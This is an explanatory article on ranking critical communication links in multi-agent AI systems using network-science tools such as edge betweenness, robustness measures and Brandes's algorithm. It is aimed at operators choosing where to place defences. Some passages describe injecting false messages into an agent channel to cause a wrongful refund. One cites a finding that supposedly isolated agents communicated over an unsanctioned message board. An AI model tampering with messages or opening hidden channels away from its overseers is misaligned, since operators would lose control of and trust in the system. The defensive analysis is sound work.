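# Ranking the critical communication links in multi-agent AI systems: edge betweenness and its local substitutes

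## What makes a link between agents critical

A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents that work on a shared task by sending each other messages. Each agent is an instance of an AI model with its own role, instructions and context. In a customer-service system, for example, one agent talks to the customer, one looks up the order, one handles refund policy, one carries out the transaction, and a supervisor makes the decision. A link is a channel through which one agent sends messages to another. Some links matter much more than others, and an operator who can watch only a few needs a way to choose them. Network science, which represents systems such as power grids and friendships as points joined by lines, offers several ways to rank links. The best known, edge betweenness, requires a map of the whole system. Simpler scores require only the surroundings of each link, but it is not obvious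 how much they miss.

### The communication graph

A system's communication graph shows each agent as a point, called a node, and each link as a line, called an edge. If messages flow only one way along a link, the edge is drawn as an arrow. In *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, an arrow from agent A to agent B means that B observes what A has written.

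A few network shapes are common in multi-agent systems. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) built small versions of them in *MESA* to test a method for ranking links. They count a two-way channel as two links. The last column lists published frameworks or methods that use each shape.

| Shape | Who sends to whom | Agents | One-way links | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent to the next | 5 | 4 | ChatDev, MetaGPT |
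| Ring | Each agent to the next, the last back to the first | 5 | 5 | Round-robin debate |
| Hub | Everyone to and from one central agent | 5 | 8 | LangGraph, Magentic-One |
| Hierarchy | Supervisors to and from the agents below them | 6 | 10 | Nested chats in AutoGen |
| Mesh | Everyone to everyone | 5 | 20 | AgentVerse, debate |

The way agents are connected determines what information each one can have. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a chain for writing code in which a designer, a coder, a reviewer and a tester each receive the previous agent's output and pass on their own, but cannot send anything back. In the hub version, the specialists communicate only with a central orchestrator. In the mesh version, each agent's instructions list its peers, and it may hand work to any of them.

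The remaining terms are easiest to learn from an example with nine agents, whose links all run both ways. Agents 1 to 4 are all linked to each other, as are agents 5 to 8, which makes six links in each group. Only one link, 4–5, joins the two groups. Agent 9 is linked only to agent 1, bringing the total to 14 links.

An agent's degree is the number of links it has. Agents 1, 4 and 5 have degree 4, agent 9 has degree 1, and the other five have degree 3. A path is a sequence of links from one agent to another, and a shortest path is one with the fewest links. The shortest path from agent 9 to agent 8 is 9–1–4–5–8, which has four links. Path length matters because a message that passes only between neighbours needs one round of communication per link. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) capped the number of rounds at twice the graph's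 diameter plus one in experiments where up to 100 agents could talk only to their direct neighbours. The diameter, in its usual sense, is the length of the longest shortest path between any two agents. For the nine agents it is four, so the rule would allow nine rounds.

A component is a set of agents that can all reach each other, directly or through others, and cannot reach anyone outside the set. The nine agents form one component. A bridge is a link whose removal cuts a component in two. Only 4–5 and 1–9 are bridges here. The other links have alternative routes around them; without 1–2, for example, agent 1 can still reach agent 2 through agent 3 or agent 4. Cutting 4–5 splits the agents almost evenly, into a group of five (1, 2, 3, 4 and 9) and a group of four (5, 6, 7 and 8), while cutting 1–9 separates only agent 9 from the other eight.

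Every link in a chain, a hub or a strict tree is a bridge, so checking for bridges doesn't show which links matter most. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses a tree of 15 agents in which eight pass their answers to four, the four to two, and the two to one at the top. All 14 links are bridges, but cutting one just below the top separates seven agents from the rest, while cutting one at the bottom separates only one. A ring with two-way links has no bridges, since cutting any one link leaves a chain, which still connects every agent. In a five-agent mesh, isolating an agent requires cutting four two-way channels.

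### Random failure and targeted removal

The idea that a network can withstand random failures but collapse under a few targeted attacks goes back to a 2000 physics paper by Albert, Jeong and Barabási. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes, 20,000 links and therefore an average degree of 4. Barabási himself, in his textbook *Network Science*, credits the paper with starting the scientific study of network robustness.

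The two networks differed in how evenly their links were distributed. For the even one, the physicists joined every pair of nodes with the same small probability, so most nodes had close to the average number of links. They grew the uneven one, known as a scale-free network, one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. As a result, most of its nodes have very few links and a handful have a great many.

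The physicists then deleted nodes, either at random to imitate breakdowns, or in descending order of degree to imitate an attack by someone who knows the network. After deletions, they measured the share of nodes in the largest component and the average length of the shortest paths (which they call the diameter, though the term usually means the length of the longest of these paths).

In the scale-free network, deleting the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the average path length, while deleting 5% at random left it unchanged. Targeted removal of 18% of the nodes broke the network into small pieces. When 18% were removed at random, a component of about 8,000 nodes remained, and none of the fragments that broke off had more than five nodes. A large component survived even after 45% of the nodes were removed at random. Nearly all the nodes in such a network have few links, so a random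 deletion nearly always removes one of these.

Real networks behaved the same way. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5% of nodes did not change the average path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network broke into disconnected fragments when targeted removal reached around 3%. For a sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages, that threshold was 6.7%.

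Albert and colleagues report that the even network breaks apart when 28% of its nodes are removed, whether randomly or by targeting, but this figure should be cited with a warning because a later review conflicts with it. Albert and Barabási's *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* calculates that a random network falls apart under random removal when the share of deleted nodes reaches 1 − 1/k, where k is the average degree. With k = 4, that is 75%. The review also finds that targeted removal breaks the even network much earlier than random removal does. If anything, this strengthens the case for ranking, because the order of removal then matters in the even network as well as in the one with extreme hubs.

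The percentages do not carry over to links between AI agents. The experiment removed nodes, and as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* points out, losing a node does more damage than losing one link because all the node's links go with it. The systems in the table above are also on a very different scale, with five or six agents each. Still, a five-agent hub shows the same contrast. A randomly removed agent has a four in five chance of being a specialist, and the other four agents can then still communicate. If the central agent is removed, no agent can reach another. But a system can have an obvious critical agent without having a critical link that stands out. In this hub, cutting any of the four two-way channels isolates exactly one specialist.

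The procedure does carry over. Researchers rank the parts by supposed importance, remove them in that order, and measure how fast the largest component shrinks.

### Two meanings of "critical"

So far, a link has been critical if removing it disconnects the system. A link can also be critical because the system produces a wrong result when the link carries false information. For language-model agents, this may be the more worrying case. The result is wrong even though every message arrives and every agent does its job.

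Li and colleagues define a channel's criticality as the damage that follows if hostile content passes through it. They distinguish this from exposure, which is whether a particular attacker could get content into that channel at all. They count an attack as successful only if the system solves the task correctly when left alone and fails when tampered with. In their example, an attacker rewrites a message from the agent that reads the order database, and the system approves a refund it should have denied.

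The two meanings can rank different links as most critical. Suppose that in the nine-agent example agent 9 holds the order records, agent 2 decides on refunds, and agents 5 to 8 only polish the wording of the reply. By the connection test, 4–5 is more critical than 1–9, because losing it cuts four agents off from the main group instead of one. But a lie on 1–9 could reverse any decision, while a lie on 4–5 might produce nothing worse than an odd sentence. If the jobs were swapped, the ranking by the harm a lie could do would reverse. The graph is the same in both cases, so no score computed from the graph alone could rank the links correctly in both.

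Redundancy can also make a central link less critical. Li and colleagues observe that a link may lie on many paths while the information it carries is available elsewhere. An agent that holds its own copy of the facts can catch a false message, however central the link that delivered it. A lost message is also easier to notice than a false one. An agent that expects a report can be told to stop when none comes, whereas a false report looks like any other. Authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the contents are true.

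*Bridges in social networks* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar-sounding distinction between structural bridges, which hold a network together, and functional bridges, which speed the flow of information between groups even where the network would stay connected without them. This usefully refines the first meaning, but both kinds of bridge concern whether information arrives, not whether it is true. Most classical link rankings measure connection or flow. Whether they also predict wrong outcomes has to be tested, so researchers have started to corrupt the messages of language-model agents one link at a time.

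### Why rank links at all

Whether it makes sense to check every message on every link for false information depends on the check. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a defence that places gates on the channels between agents. A simple gate takes about 5 milliseconds, while one call to the planning agent takes nearly 8 seconds when it runs on GPT-5, so speed alone is no reason to limit such gates to certain links. The system also calls a language model five times for each piece of work to act as a verifier, and these calls account for most of the time and tokens.

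Time is not the only cost. Li and colleagues tried a detector that compares the claims in a message with the receiver's evidence from other sources. When the detector objects, the system withholds the message and redoes the rest of the work. They put it on every link of a customer-service system, and, for comparison, on a randomly chosen fifth of the links:

| | A random fifth of links | Every link |
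|---|---|---|
| Detector calls | 2,925 | 13,990 |
| Seconds per configuration | 1,169 | 3,897 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy with no attack | 97.4% | 90.9% |

Checking every message made the system noticeably worse at its ordinary job because the detector inspected more messages at nearly the same false-alarm rate. A better detector would do less damage, but any detector that sometimes flags harmless messages will do more damage the more of them it inspects.

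Operators can also use a ranking to find links to remove. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists AgentPrune, which removes redundant links to save tokens, among the methods for designing agent communication. If a ranking wrongly put an important link at the bottom, an operator who pruned by that ranking could remove it.

Links can be ranked by a global or a local score. A global score, such as edge betweenness, requires the whole communication graph, while a local score uses only the agents within a fixed number of steps of the link's two ends. The same trade-off arose in the attack experiments of 2000. Degree is a local score for nodes, since counting a node's links normally requires no map of the network. On the Web, however, opening a page reveals only its outgoing links. Counting the incoming ones requires a map of the entire Web, so the physicists ranked pages by outgoing links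 alone, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* explains.

In many agent systems, the full communication graph is easy to obtain. Li and colleagues note that the operator declares it in the configuration before the system runs, and with nine agents any score is quick to compute. The argument for local scores applies mainly to systems that are much larger, or whose links form during the work, as when agents in a mesh choose whom to ask.

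A local score can miss a change in how critical a link is. In the nine-agent example, if a link is added between agents 8 and 9, 4–5 is no longer a bridge, because messages between the groups can also travel along 4–1–9–8–5. It becomes what Kim and colleagues call a local bridge, a link whose loss leaves the network connected but puts its two ends more than two steps apart. A score that uses only the agents within one step of agent 4 or 5, and the links among them, gives 4–5 the same value before and after the change, because agent 9 is two steps from both.

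## Drawing the communication graph and choosing the measure of damage

In the nine-agent example, 4–5 was no longer a bridge after one link, 8–9, was added. Any ranking therefore depends on which links the operator has drawn. It also depends on how the operator measures damage, because two reasonable measures can rank the same links differently. The operator has to choose both the links and the measure before computing any score.

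### Declared links and used links

A system's configuration lists the declared links, which are the channels that agents may use, while the record of a run shows which links they did use. For example, a five-agent mesh declares 20 one-way links, but if one agent asks two others a question and both answer, the task uses only four. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between a fairly stable picture of how the team is organised and a dynamic graph of each run, whose edges record who communicated, what they exchanged and how that affected later actions.

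Li and colleagues rank links on the "activated graph", which includes a link only if the receiving agent consumes the message before the system produces its outcome. Otherwise, an idle link could get a high score from its position alone. Suppose that agents 5 to 8 in the nine-agent example polish only long replies. In a run with a short reply, link 4–5 carries no messages, but removing it would still split the declared graph more evenly than removing any other link.

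The activated graph depends on which tasks the operator happened to run, so it can miss important links. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* describes graphs that include people as nodes, with edges for approval and escalation. An escalation link may go unused in fifty test runs and be essential in the next. It seems sensible to score the used links and review the unused ones by hand, especially before pruning anything.

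*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes a way to recover the graph when the operator has only the execution records. A language model proposes at most 24 relations between agents and cites one or two passages of the record for each. A rule-based checker then rejects any relation whose passage does not support it, and another step classifies the overall shape. To test the result, the researchers had a small model diagnose failures. Its macro-F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, was 0.173 without the shape, 0.346 with the recovered shape and 0.350 with the true one. One recovery can serve many runs as long as the orchestration stays fixed. But the test used four broad shape labels, and a method can get the shape right while missing individual links that a link ranking needs.

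A communication graph drawn from a correct configuration may still omit some channels. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated over a message board their operators had not sanctioned.

### Direction, traffic and time

The direction of communication usually matters for agents. When links run one way, researchers often replace the ordinary component with the strongly connected component, in which every agent can reach every other by following the arrows. This works badly for a one-way chain, where no agent can reply to an earlier one, so the largest strongly connected component contains a single agent even before any link is cut. Ignoring the arrows is no better, because it treats the last agent as able to reach the first.

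Counting the ordered pairs in which the sender can reach the receiver avoids both problems. A one-way chain of five agents has 10 such pairs out of a possible 20. Cutting the first link leaves six and cutting the second leaves four, so the count shows a difference between the links that the strongly connected component does not.

Weighting links by traffic is risky because, as Li and colleagues warn, the volume of communication is not the same as its importance. A two-word message approving a refund may matter more than a polite draft reply of several hundred words. Path calculations also normally treat a larger weight as a longer distance, so an operator who wants busy links to count as close has to invert the weights. An unweighted graph is the safer default unless the operator is worried about congestion or cost.

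Links can also change. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* describes AMAS, which picks a different interaction structure for each input, and AgentDropout, which drops low-contribution agents and their links between rounds. Satellite networks have the same difficulty because their links change every few tens of seconds. *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats such a network as a series of snapshots and requires any evaluation to state which snapshot it refers to. For agents, the natural snapshot is one run, or one round within a run.

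Merging snapshots can create routes that never existed. If agent A writes to B only in some runs, and B writes to C only in others, the merged graph contains a path from A to C that no message could have taken. The same problem arises within a single run if B writes to C only before it hears from A, because nothing from A can then reach C through B.

It makes sense to score only links that meet some minimum level of use, such as appearing in a tenth of recent runs, because an operator can't install a check on a link that appears once and vanishes. The exact threshold is a judgement call, and links that can trigger irreversible actions should probably be scored however rare they are.

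Temporary agents require a similar compromise. If a supervisor creates ten research agents for one task and none for the next, the operator can draw a single node for the role. This keeps the ranking comparable between runs but hides redundancy. The link from "research" to the supervisor may look like a bridge even though ten agents are doing the same search and losing any one channel would do little damage.

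Shared memory is harder to draw because agents that use it don't address each other. It is also common. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* analyses 851 execution records in its main collection, and 430 of them come from systems with a shared message pool. The operator can draw the pool as a node with a link in and a link out for each agent, which makes ten one-way links for five agents. This shows where a check could be placed, but it makes every path between agents run through the pool. Alternatively, the operator can draw a link from each agent that wrote an entry to each agent that read it, which shows whose information reached whom. If the pool is a node, measures of damage should still count only agents.

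An agent can also read an entry without acting on it. In one record from that collection, a reviewer asked that a file-transfer tool support interrupted transfers and verify incomplete files. The request was available in the pool, but the tester added tests for an unrelated square function, and the next review accepted them. The link from reviewer to tester therefore belongs in a graph of available information but not in a graph of information that changed what an agent did.

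### Missing and false links

Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of imperfect information on network attack*, measured how much an inaccurate map harms a ranking. They built networks of 2,500 nodes with an average degree of 4, or about 5,000 links. For each network they made a faulty copy that left out a random 25% of the true links, added the same number of false ones, or did both. They repeatedly picked the top-ranked node on the faulty copy, deleted it from both versions, and measured the largest component of the true network.

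In networks without hubs, missing links weakened the attack much more than the same number of false links. Node betweenness, which counts shortest paths through a node, still beat degree when the map had both kinds of error at the 25% level. In networks dominated by hubs, even with 75% of true links missing and as many false links as true ones, the errors made little difference until the attack had halved the largest component, because random errors rarely make hubs look like ordinary nodes or vice versa.

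Melchionna and colleagues conclude that someone inferring a hub-free network from noisy data should lean towards including doubtful links. It isn't clear that this advice applies to ranking links, because their experiments removed nodes and they left attacks on links for future work. In the nine-agent example, the two possible errors seem to have different consequences. If the operator omits a real 8–9 link, 4–5 wrongly appears to be a bridge, and the operator may protect it more than necessary. If the operator draws an 8–9 link that doesn't exist, the graph hides the fact that 4–5 is a bridge. A cautious operator could rank the links twice, with and without the doubtful ones, and protect any link that comes near the top in either ranking.

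### Five measures of damage

In the formulas below, N is the number of agents and L is the number of links. S(k) is the share of agents in the largest component after k cuts, and d(v,w) is the number of links on the shortest path between agents v and w.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Largest component | S = agents in the largest component ÷ N |
| Pairs still connected | P = sum of n(n − 1) over all components of size n, ÷ N(N − 1) |
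| Average inverse shortest-path length | E = sum of 1/d(v,w) over all ordered pairs, ÷ N(N − 1) |
| Robustness | R = [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(L)] ÷ L |
| Links needed to reach a target t | K = the smallest k for which S(k) ≤ t |

The inverse in E deals with disconnected agents. Two agents with no path between them are infinitely far apart, so one such pair makes the plain average path length infinite. *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (Holme, Kim and colleagues, 2002) therefore averages 1/d and counts an unreachable pair as zero. Averaging only within the largest component would also keep the average finite, but it can make damage look like an improvement. In the nine-agent example, the average path is 2.06 links long before link 4–5 is cut and 1.3 within the largest component afterward.

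On the intact graph, 14 pairs of agents are one link apart, nine are two apart, ten are three apart and three are four apart. The inverse distances add up to 14 + 9/2 + 10/3 + 3/4 = 22.58, and dividing by the 36 pairs gives an average of 0.627. Counting each pair in both directions gives the same average when links run both ways. After cutting 4–5, 13 pairs are one link apart, three are two apart and 20 have no path, so the average is 14.5/36 = 0.403. The table compares this cut with two others.

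| Link cut | Largest component | Pairs still connected | Average inverse path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 36 of 36 | 0.627 |
| 4–5 | 5 of 9 | 16 of 36 | 0.403 |
| 1–9 | 8 of 9 | 28 of 36 | 0.528 |
| 1–4 | 9 of 9 | 36 of 36 | 0.591 |

All three measures rank 4–5 first and 1–9 second. They differ on 1–4, a link inside the first group. Its loss disconnects nobody, and so counts as harmless under the first two measures, but lengthens every path from agents 1 and 9 to the second group. Such links are more common in more redundant systems. *Information Theory Perspective on Network Robustness* (2014) points out that an attacker can strip a network down to a spanning tree, the fewest links that keep everyone connected, without shrinking the largest component. In a five-agent mesh, that means losing six of the ten two-way channels.

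Holme and colleagues found an extreme case in a network of 1,500 nodes and 4,500 links, where nearly all links join close neighbours and about 1% are long shortcuts. They cut 1% of the links one at a time, always removing the link with the highest edge betweenness and recalculating after each cut. The fraction of nodes that could still reach one another was 1.00 to two decimal places, but the average inverse path length fell to 54% of its original value. After such damage, agents that relay messages across one link per round could run out of rounds before the information arrives.

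Hu and colleagues point out that the average inverse path length, E, mixes up lost connections and detours. E may fall because a few pairs have lost contact or because many pairs now take a longer route, and an operator would respond to these quite differently. E is best read alongside the number of pairs still connected.

R and K describe a whole sequence of cuts. *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks* (2011) introduced R for the removal of nodes, because the usual measure reported only the point of collapse and ignored the damage before it. *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks* (Zeng and Liu, 2012) adapted R to links. In a two-way chain of five agents, cutting links from one end inwards leaves largest components of 4, 3, 2 and 1 agents, so R = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5. Cutting the two middle links first leaves 3, 2, 2 and 1, so R = 0.4. If the target is a largest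 component of at most two agents, the first order needs three cuts and the second needs two.

Both measures need adjusting for small systems. Studies of large networks often set the target at 10% of the nodes. With nine agents, 10% is less than one agent, so the nearest achievable target is total isolation, which requires cutting all 14 links, in any order. A target of half the agents is more informative, and cutting links 4–5 and 1–9 meets it.

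R averages over the removal of every link, including the last few, when the system has already collapsed. An operator who can act on only three links cares only about the first three removals. *I Accidentally the Whole Internet* (2016) therefore uses a shortened version of R that stops after a chosen number of cuts. In its tests, repeatedly cutting the link with the highest betweenness disconnected 10% of the nodes after 1% of the links were cut, and half of the nodes after 20%.

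None of the five measures registers whether a false message would change the system's answer, which takes experiments that corrupt messages.

### How the winner changes with the measure

Two 2026 benchmarks compare methods of breaking up networks under several measures of damage. Both remove nodes, which correspond to whole agents, rather than individual links, and both ignore direction and traffic. They still show how much the choice of measure can matter when everything else stays the same.

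Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *NETBREAKER*, ran 30 methods on 185 networks of between 14 and 1.69 million nodes. They ranked the methods on each network, placed failed runs last, and averaged the ranks. A different method won on each of three measures:

| Measure | Best method | Average rank | Runner-up | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes removed before the largest component falls to 10% | BPD | 4.45 | CoreHD | 4.83 |
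| Area under the largest-component curve up to that point | Explosive Immunization | 3.37 | Collective Influence | 6.45 |
| Average share of pairs still connected up to that point | One-pass betweenness | 8.46 | PageRank | 8.59 |

BPD searches for a small set of nodes whose removal breaks every loop in the network, then breaks up the trees that remain. Explosive Immunization works backwards, starting from an empty network and adding nodes in an order that delays the growth of a large component. The area in the second row is similar to R, but it stops at the target.

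The third row may be misleading. Random removal came fifth on that measure, ahead of 25 methods designed or adapted for the job, probably because the measure is averaged over the steps each method takes to reach the target. A slow method's average includes many steps at which the network is already badly damaged, while a fast method's average consists mostly of steps at which the network is still largely intact. In the median network, random removal had to delete 77% of the nodes to reach the target, while BPD needed 11%. Comparing the share of connected pairs after the same number of removals would avoid the problem.

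The best method also depends on network size. Yang and colleagues compared one representative method from each family across networks of different sizes. BPD ranked best overall for reaching the target, but recalculated betweenness beat it on networks with fewer than 1,000 nodes, which include nearly any system of agents an operator would draw today.

Hu and colleagues found a milder disagreement between measures. Their main comparison covers ten methods on three kinds of artificial network, with ten examples of each kind at each of four sizes. The number of removals needed to reach a target and the area under the curve mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 across methods, but some pairs of methods swapped places. On scale-free networks of 800 nodes, GND, which looks for a bottleneck and removes the nodes along it, reached the 1% target after deleting 39.6% of the nodes. CoreHD,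 which keeps removing the best-connected node from the looped part of the network, needed 46.7%. But CoreHD did better by area, where lower means faster damage, at 0.234 against 0.255. GND's cuts produce a steep drop late in the sequence, while CoreHD damages the network steadily.

The overall winner changed less than these reversals might suggest. At 800 nodes, versions of Collective Influence, which scores a node by its own degree and the degrees of nodes a few steps away, led on both measures in all three kinds of network. On scale-free networks of 200 nodes, GND needed the fewest removals and Collective Influence had the smallest area. Hu and colleagues add that when the budget is very small, the ranking of methods depends mainly on how good the first few picks are, which they call a local question. Local scores for links would have to be compared directly with betweenness to see whether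 this helps them.

The choice of damage measure can also change how strategies for removing links rank, though the evidence is thinner. Holme and colleagues removed links from a map of Internet traffic in four different orders. After about half the links were gone, recalculated betweenness had done the most damage by both inverse path length and the size of the largest component. Recalculated degree came second by inverse path length, and one-pass betweenness by the size of the largest component.

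Protecting a network against the loss of nodes can make it more vulnerable to the loss of links. Zeng and Liu rewired 100-node scale-free networks to withstand node removal, keeping every node's degree the same. Robustness to node removal rose from 0.201 to 0.352, but robustness to link removal fell from 0.429 to 0.343. A system designed to survive the loss of its most important agents may therefore be easier to break by cutting links.

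## Ranking links by edge betweenness

Edge betweenness measures how often a link lies on the shortest paths between agents. If every agent sent one message to every other, and every message took a shortest path, the link with the highest score would carry the most messages. The calculation requires a complete list of links but not the contents of the messages.

### The formula

The edge betweenness of a link e is

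B(e) = sum of σ(s,t,e) ÷ σ(s,t) over all pairs of agents s and t

where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ(s,t,e) is the number of those paths that use e. A pair with only one shortest path gives one point to every link on it. If a pair has two shortest paths, each path is worth half a point, and a link that lies on both gets the full point. Pairs with no path between them add nothing.

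When links run both ways, counting each pair of agents once is simplest. Some authors count each pair once in each direction, which doubles every score but leaves the ranking the same. Dividing all scores by the number of pairs also keeps the ranking the same and makes systems of different sizes easier to compare.

If a bridge separates *a* agents from *b* others, every path between the two groups crosses it, so its score is *a* × *b* and can be calculated without tracing paths. In the nine-agent example, link 4–5 separates five agents from four and scores 20, while link 1–9 separates one agent from eight and scores 8.

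### From committees to communities

Anthonisse (1971), in *The Rush in a Directed Graph*, defined this score for both nodes and links and called it "rush". Every node sends one unit of flow along the shortest path to every other node it can reach, and the flow divides equally if there are several shortest paths. The rush of a link is the total flow through it. Anthonisse applied it to nine committees, joining two committees whenever they had a member in common. The link between committees 4 and 6 had the highest rush, 40, and Anthonisse concluded that the person who sat on both had an important position. Anthonisse counted both directions. Counting each pair once gives 20, the same as for 4–5 in the nine-agent example, since both links separate five nodes from four.

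That report never appeared in a journal, and betweenness became well known through Linton Freeman, who defined it for nodes in 1977. Girvan and Newman (2001), in *Community structure in social and biological networks*, extended Freeman's measure to links. They wanted to find communities, which are groups of nodes with many links inside each group and few between groups. All the shortest paths between two such groups have to squeeze through the few links that join them, so those links tend to score highly. The method has four steps:

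1. Calculate the betweenness of every link.
2. Remove the link with the highest score.
3. Recalculate the scores of the links that the removal affected.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no links remain.

The pieces the network breaks into are the communities. Girvan and Newman tested this on artificial networks of 128 nodes in four equal groups, where each node had 16 links. The method put nearly every node in the right group as long as no more than six of a node's links led to other groups. They also tested it on the friendships among 34 members of a karate club that later split after a dispute. The method's first division of the network matched the two factions, with one member misplaced.

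These results are good evidence that high-scoring links tend to join separate groups. They are weaker evidence about how much damage losing those links would do, because a correct division into groups doesn't show how much the groups depended on each other.

### Brandes's algorithm

The obvious way to compute betweenness is to find the shortest paths for every pair of agents and then, for each link, add up the shares. The adding up is the slow part. Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, showed how to avoid most of it by searching once from each agent and summing the shares for all destinations in a single backward sweep. Newman independently published a similar method. Both wrote their algorithms for nodes, and Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, the longer follow-up to their community paper, set out the version for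 links:

1. Pick one agent as the source and search outwards in layers. Its neighbours are at distance 1, their neighbours that the search has not yet reached are at distance 2, and so on. This is a breadth-first search.
2. Count the shortest paths from the source to each agent. The source has a count of 1. Any other agent's count is the sum of the counts of its neighbours in the previous layer.
3. Work back from the farthest layer. Each agent w starts with one unit, for the path that ends there, and adds the scores of its links to the next layer out. It then divides the total among its links to the previous layer, in proportion to the path counts at their other ends.
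4. Repeat with every agent as the source and add up the scores for each link. If links run both ways, halve the totals, because each pair has counted twice.

In step 3, if v is in the layer before w, link v–w receives a score of σ(v)/σ(w) × (1 + δ(w)). σ(v) is the number of shortest paths from the source to v, and δ(w) is the total score of w's links to the next layer.

With agent 9 as the source in the nine-agent graph, the search reaches agent 1, then agents 2, 3 and 4, then agent 5, and finally agents 6, 7 and 8. Each has only one shortest path from agent 9, so no unit is divided. On the way back, links 5–6, 5–7 and 5–8 get 1 each. Agent 5 adds its own unit to these three, so link 4–5 gets 4. Agent 4 adds another, so link 1–4 gets 5. Links 1–2 and 1–3 get 1 each. Agent 1 adds its own unit to the scores of its three links, so link 1–9 gets 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 8. As a check, the scores of the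 source's links must add up to the number of agents it can reach, which is 8 here.

The path counts matter only when there are ties. If the operator adds a link between agents 3 and 6, agent 1 has two shortest paths to agent 7, 1–4–5–7 and 1–3–6–7. Half of agent 7's unit then goes to 5–7 and half to 6–7. Agent 8's unit splits in the same way. Agent 5 receives two halves and adds its own unit, so 4–5 gets 2, and by the same reasoning so does 3–6.

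### The nine agents, scored

Without the extra link, running the search from all nine agents and halving the totals gives these scores:

| Link | Score | Pairs that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 20 | Agents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 with agents 5 to 8 |
| 1–4 | 10 | Agents 1 and 9 with agents 4 to 8 |
| 1–9 | 8 | Agent 9 with everyone else |
| 5–6, 5–7, 5–8 | 6 each | For 5–6, agent 6 with agents 1 to 5 and 9 |
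| 2–4, 3–4 | 5 each | For 2–4, agent 2 with agents 4 to 8 |
| 1–2, 1–3 | 2 each | For 1–2, agent 2 with agents 1 and 9 |
| 2–3, 6–7, 6–8, 7–8 | 1 each | Only the two agents at its ends |

The scores add up to 74, which is also the sum of the distances between all pairs of agents. The totals match because a pair four links apart adds four points to the scores, one for each step between them. The pair counts from the inverse-path calculation give 14 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 74. The same check can be used to test betweenness code on any connected graph.

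Link 1–4 ranks above 1–9, although cutting 1–9 did more damage by all three measures in the earlier comparison. Betweenness counts the pairs of agents that use a link, without considering whether they have a good alternative. Agents 1 and 9 lose little when 1–4 is cut, because their paths to the second group can run through agent 2 or 3 with one extra step.

Betweenness also cannot rank links that occupy equivalent positions. In a five-agent hub, each two-way channel connects one specialist to the other four agents, so every channel scores 4. The links in a mesh also tie, as do those in a ring. In a two-way chain of five, the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the middle links rank highest. Of the five common shapes, betweenness can therefore rank links only in the chain and the hierarchy, unless the operator adds information about what the agents do.

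### Why scores need recalculating

After a cut, messages take other routes or stop arriving, so scores from the intact graph no longer describe the system. In the nine-agent graph, a one-pass ranking puts 4–5 first, 1–4 second and 1–9 third, but eight of 1–4's ten points come from pairs on opposite sides of 4–5. Once 4–5 is cut, those pairs have no path. The score of 1–4 drops to 2, while that of 1–9 drops only to 4, which makes 1–9 the top link. An operator who recalculates after the first cut can shrink the largest component to less than half the agents with two cuts. Following the one-pass order takes three, because the second cut disconnects no agents.

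A link's score can also rise when another link is removed. With the extra link 3–6 in place, neither 4–5 nor 3–6 is a bridge. The 20 pairs on opposite sides divide evenly between them, so each link scores 10. If 4–5 is removed, all 20 pairs must use 3–6, and its score doubles to 20. A backup link can therefore become the most critical link in the system when the main one fails.

A one-pass ranking works in this example because link 3–6 already ties for first place. Newman and Girvan describe a worse case, in which two links join a pair of groups but most paths use only one of them. The second link gets a low score on the intact network, so removing links in one-pass order may split the groups themselves before reaching it. When they ran their method on the karate club without recalculating, it failed to find the two factions. They consider recalculation the most important feature of the method,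 more important than the choice of betweenness measure. Holme and colleagues likewise found that following a recalculated ranking often does more damage than following a one-pass ranking.

This applies to an operator who is cutting links or planning for outages. A guarded link still carries messages, so if the operator guards 4–5 in the graph with the extra link, 3–6 keeps its original 10 points instead of rising to 20. For guards, it makes more sense to leave every link in place and subtract the paths that a guard already covers. In the original graph, a guard on 4–5 leaves 1–4 with two uncovered pairs and 1–9 with four, so 1–9 is again the better second choice.

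### One-way and weighted links

When links are one-way, the sum runs over ordered pairs, the search follows the direction of the links, and the totals are not halved at the end. In a one-way chain of five agents, the links again score 4, 6, 6 and 4. Each score is also the number of ordered pairs disconnected by cutting that link, because the chain has only one path between any connected pair.

Newman and Girvan usually ignored direction when they looked for communities. In a food web, for example, they wanted to know which species interact, not which one eats the other. For agents, ignoring direction can distort the scores badly. In the tree of 15 agents described earlier, where answers flow only upwards, a link just below the top scores 7 and a link at the bottom scores 3. If the operator treats the links as two-way, the scores become 56 and 14. The order stays the same, but the top link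 now looks four times as important as the bottom one instead of a little over twice. Most of the points come from messages that no agent can send, such as those from one bottom agent to another.

Weighted links have lengths, and the shortest path is the one with the smallest total length. Brandes replaces the breadth-first search with Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the search to the nearest agent not yet reached. The rest of the method changes little. The main risk is forgetting to invert message counts, since software such as NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, treats weights as distances.

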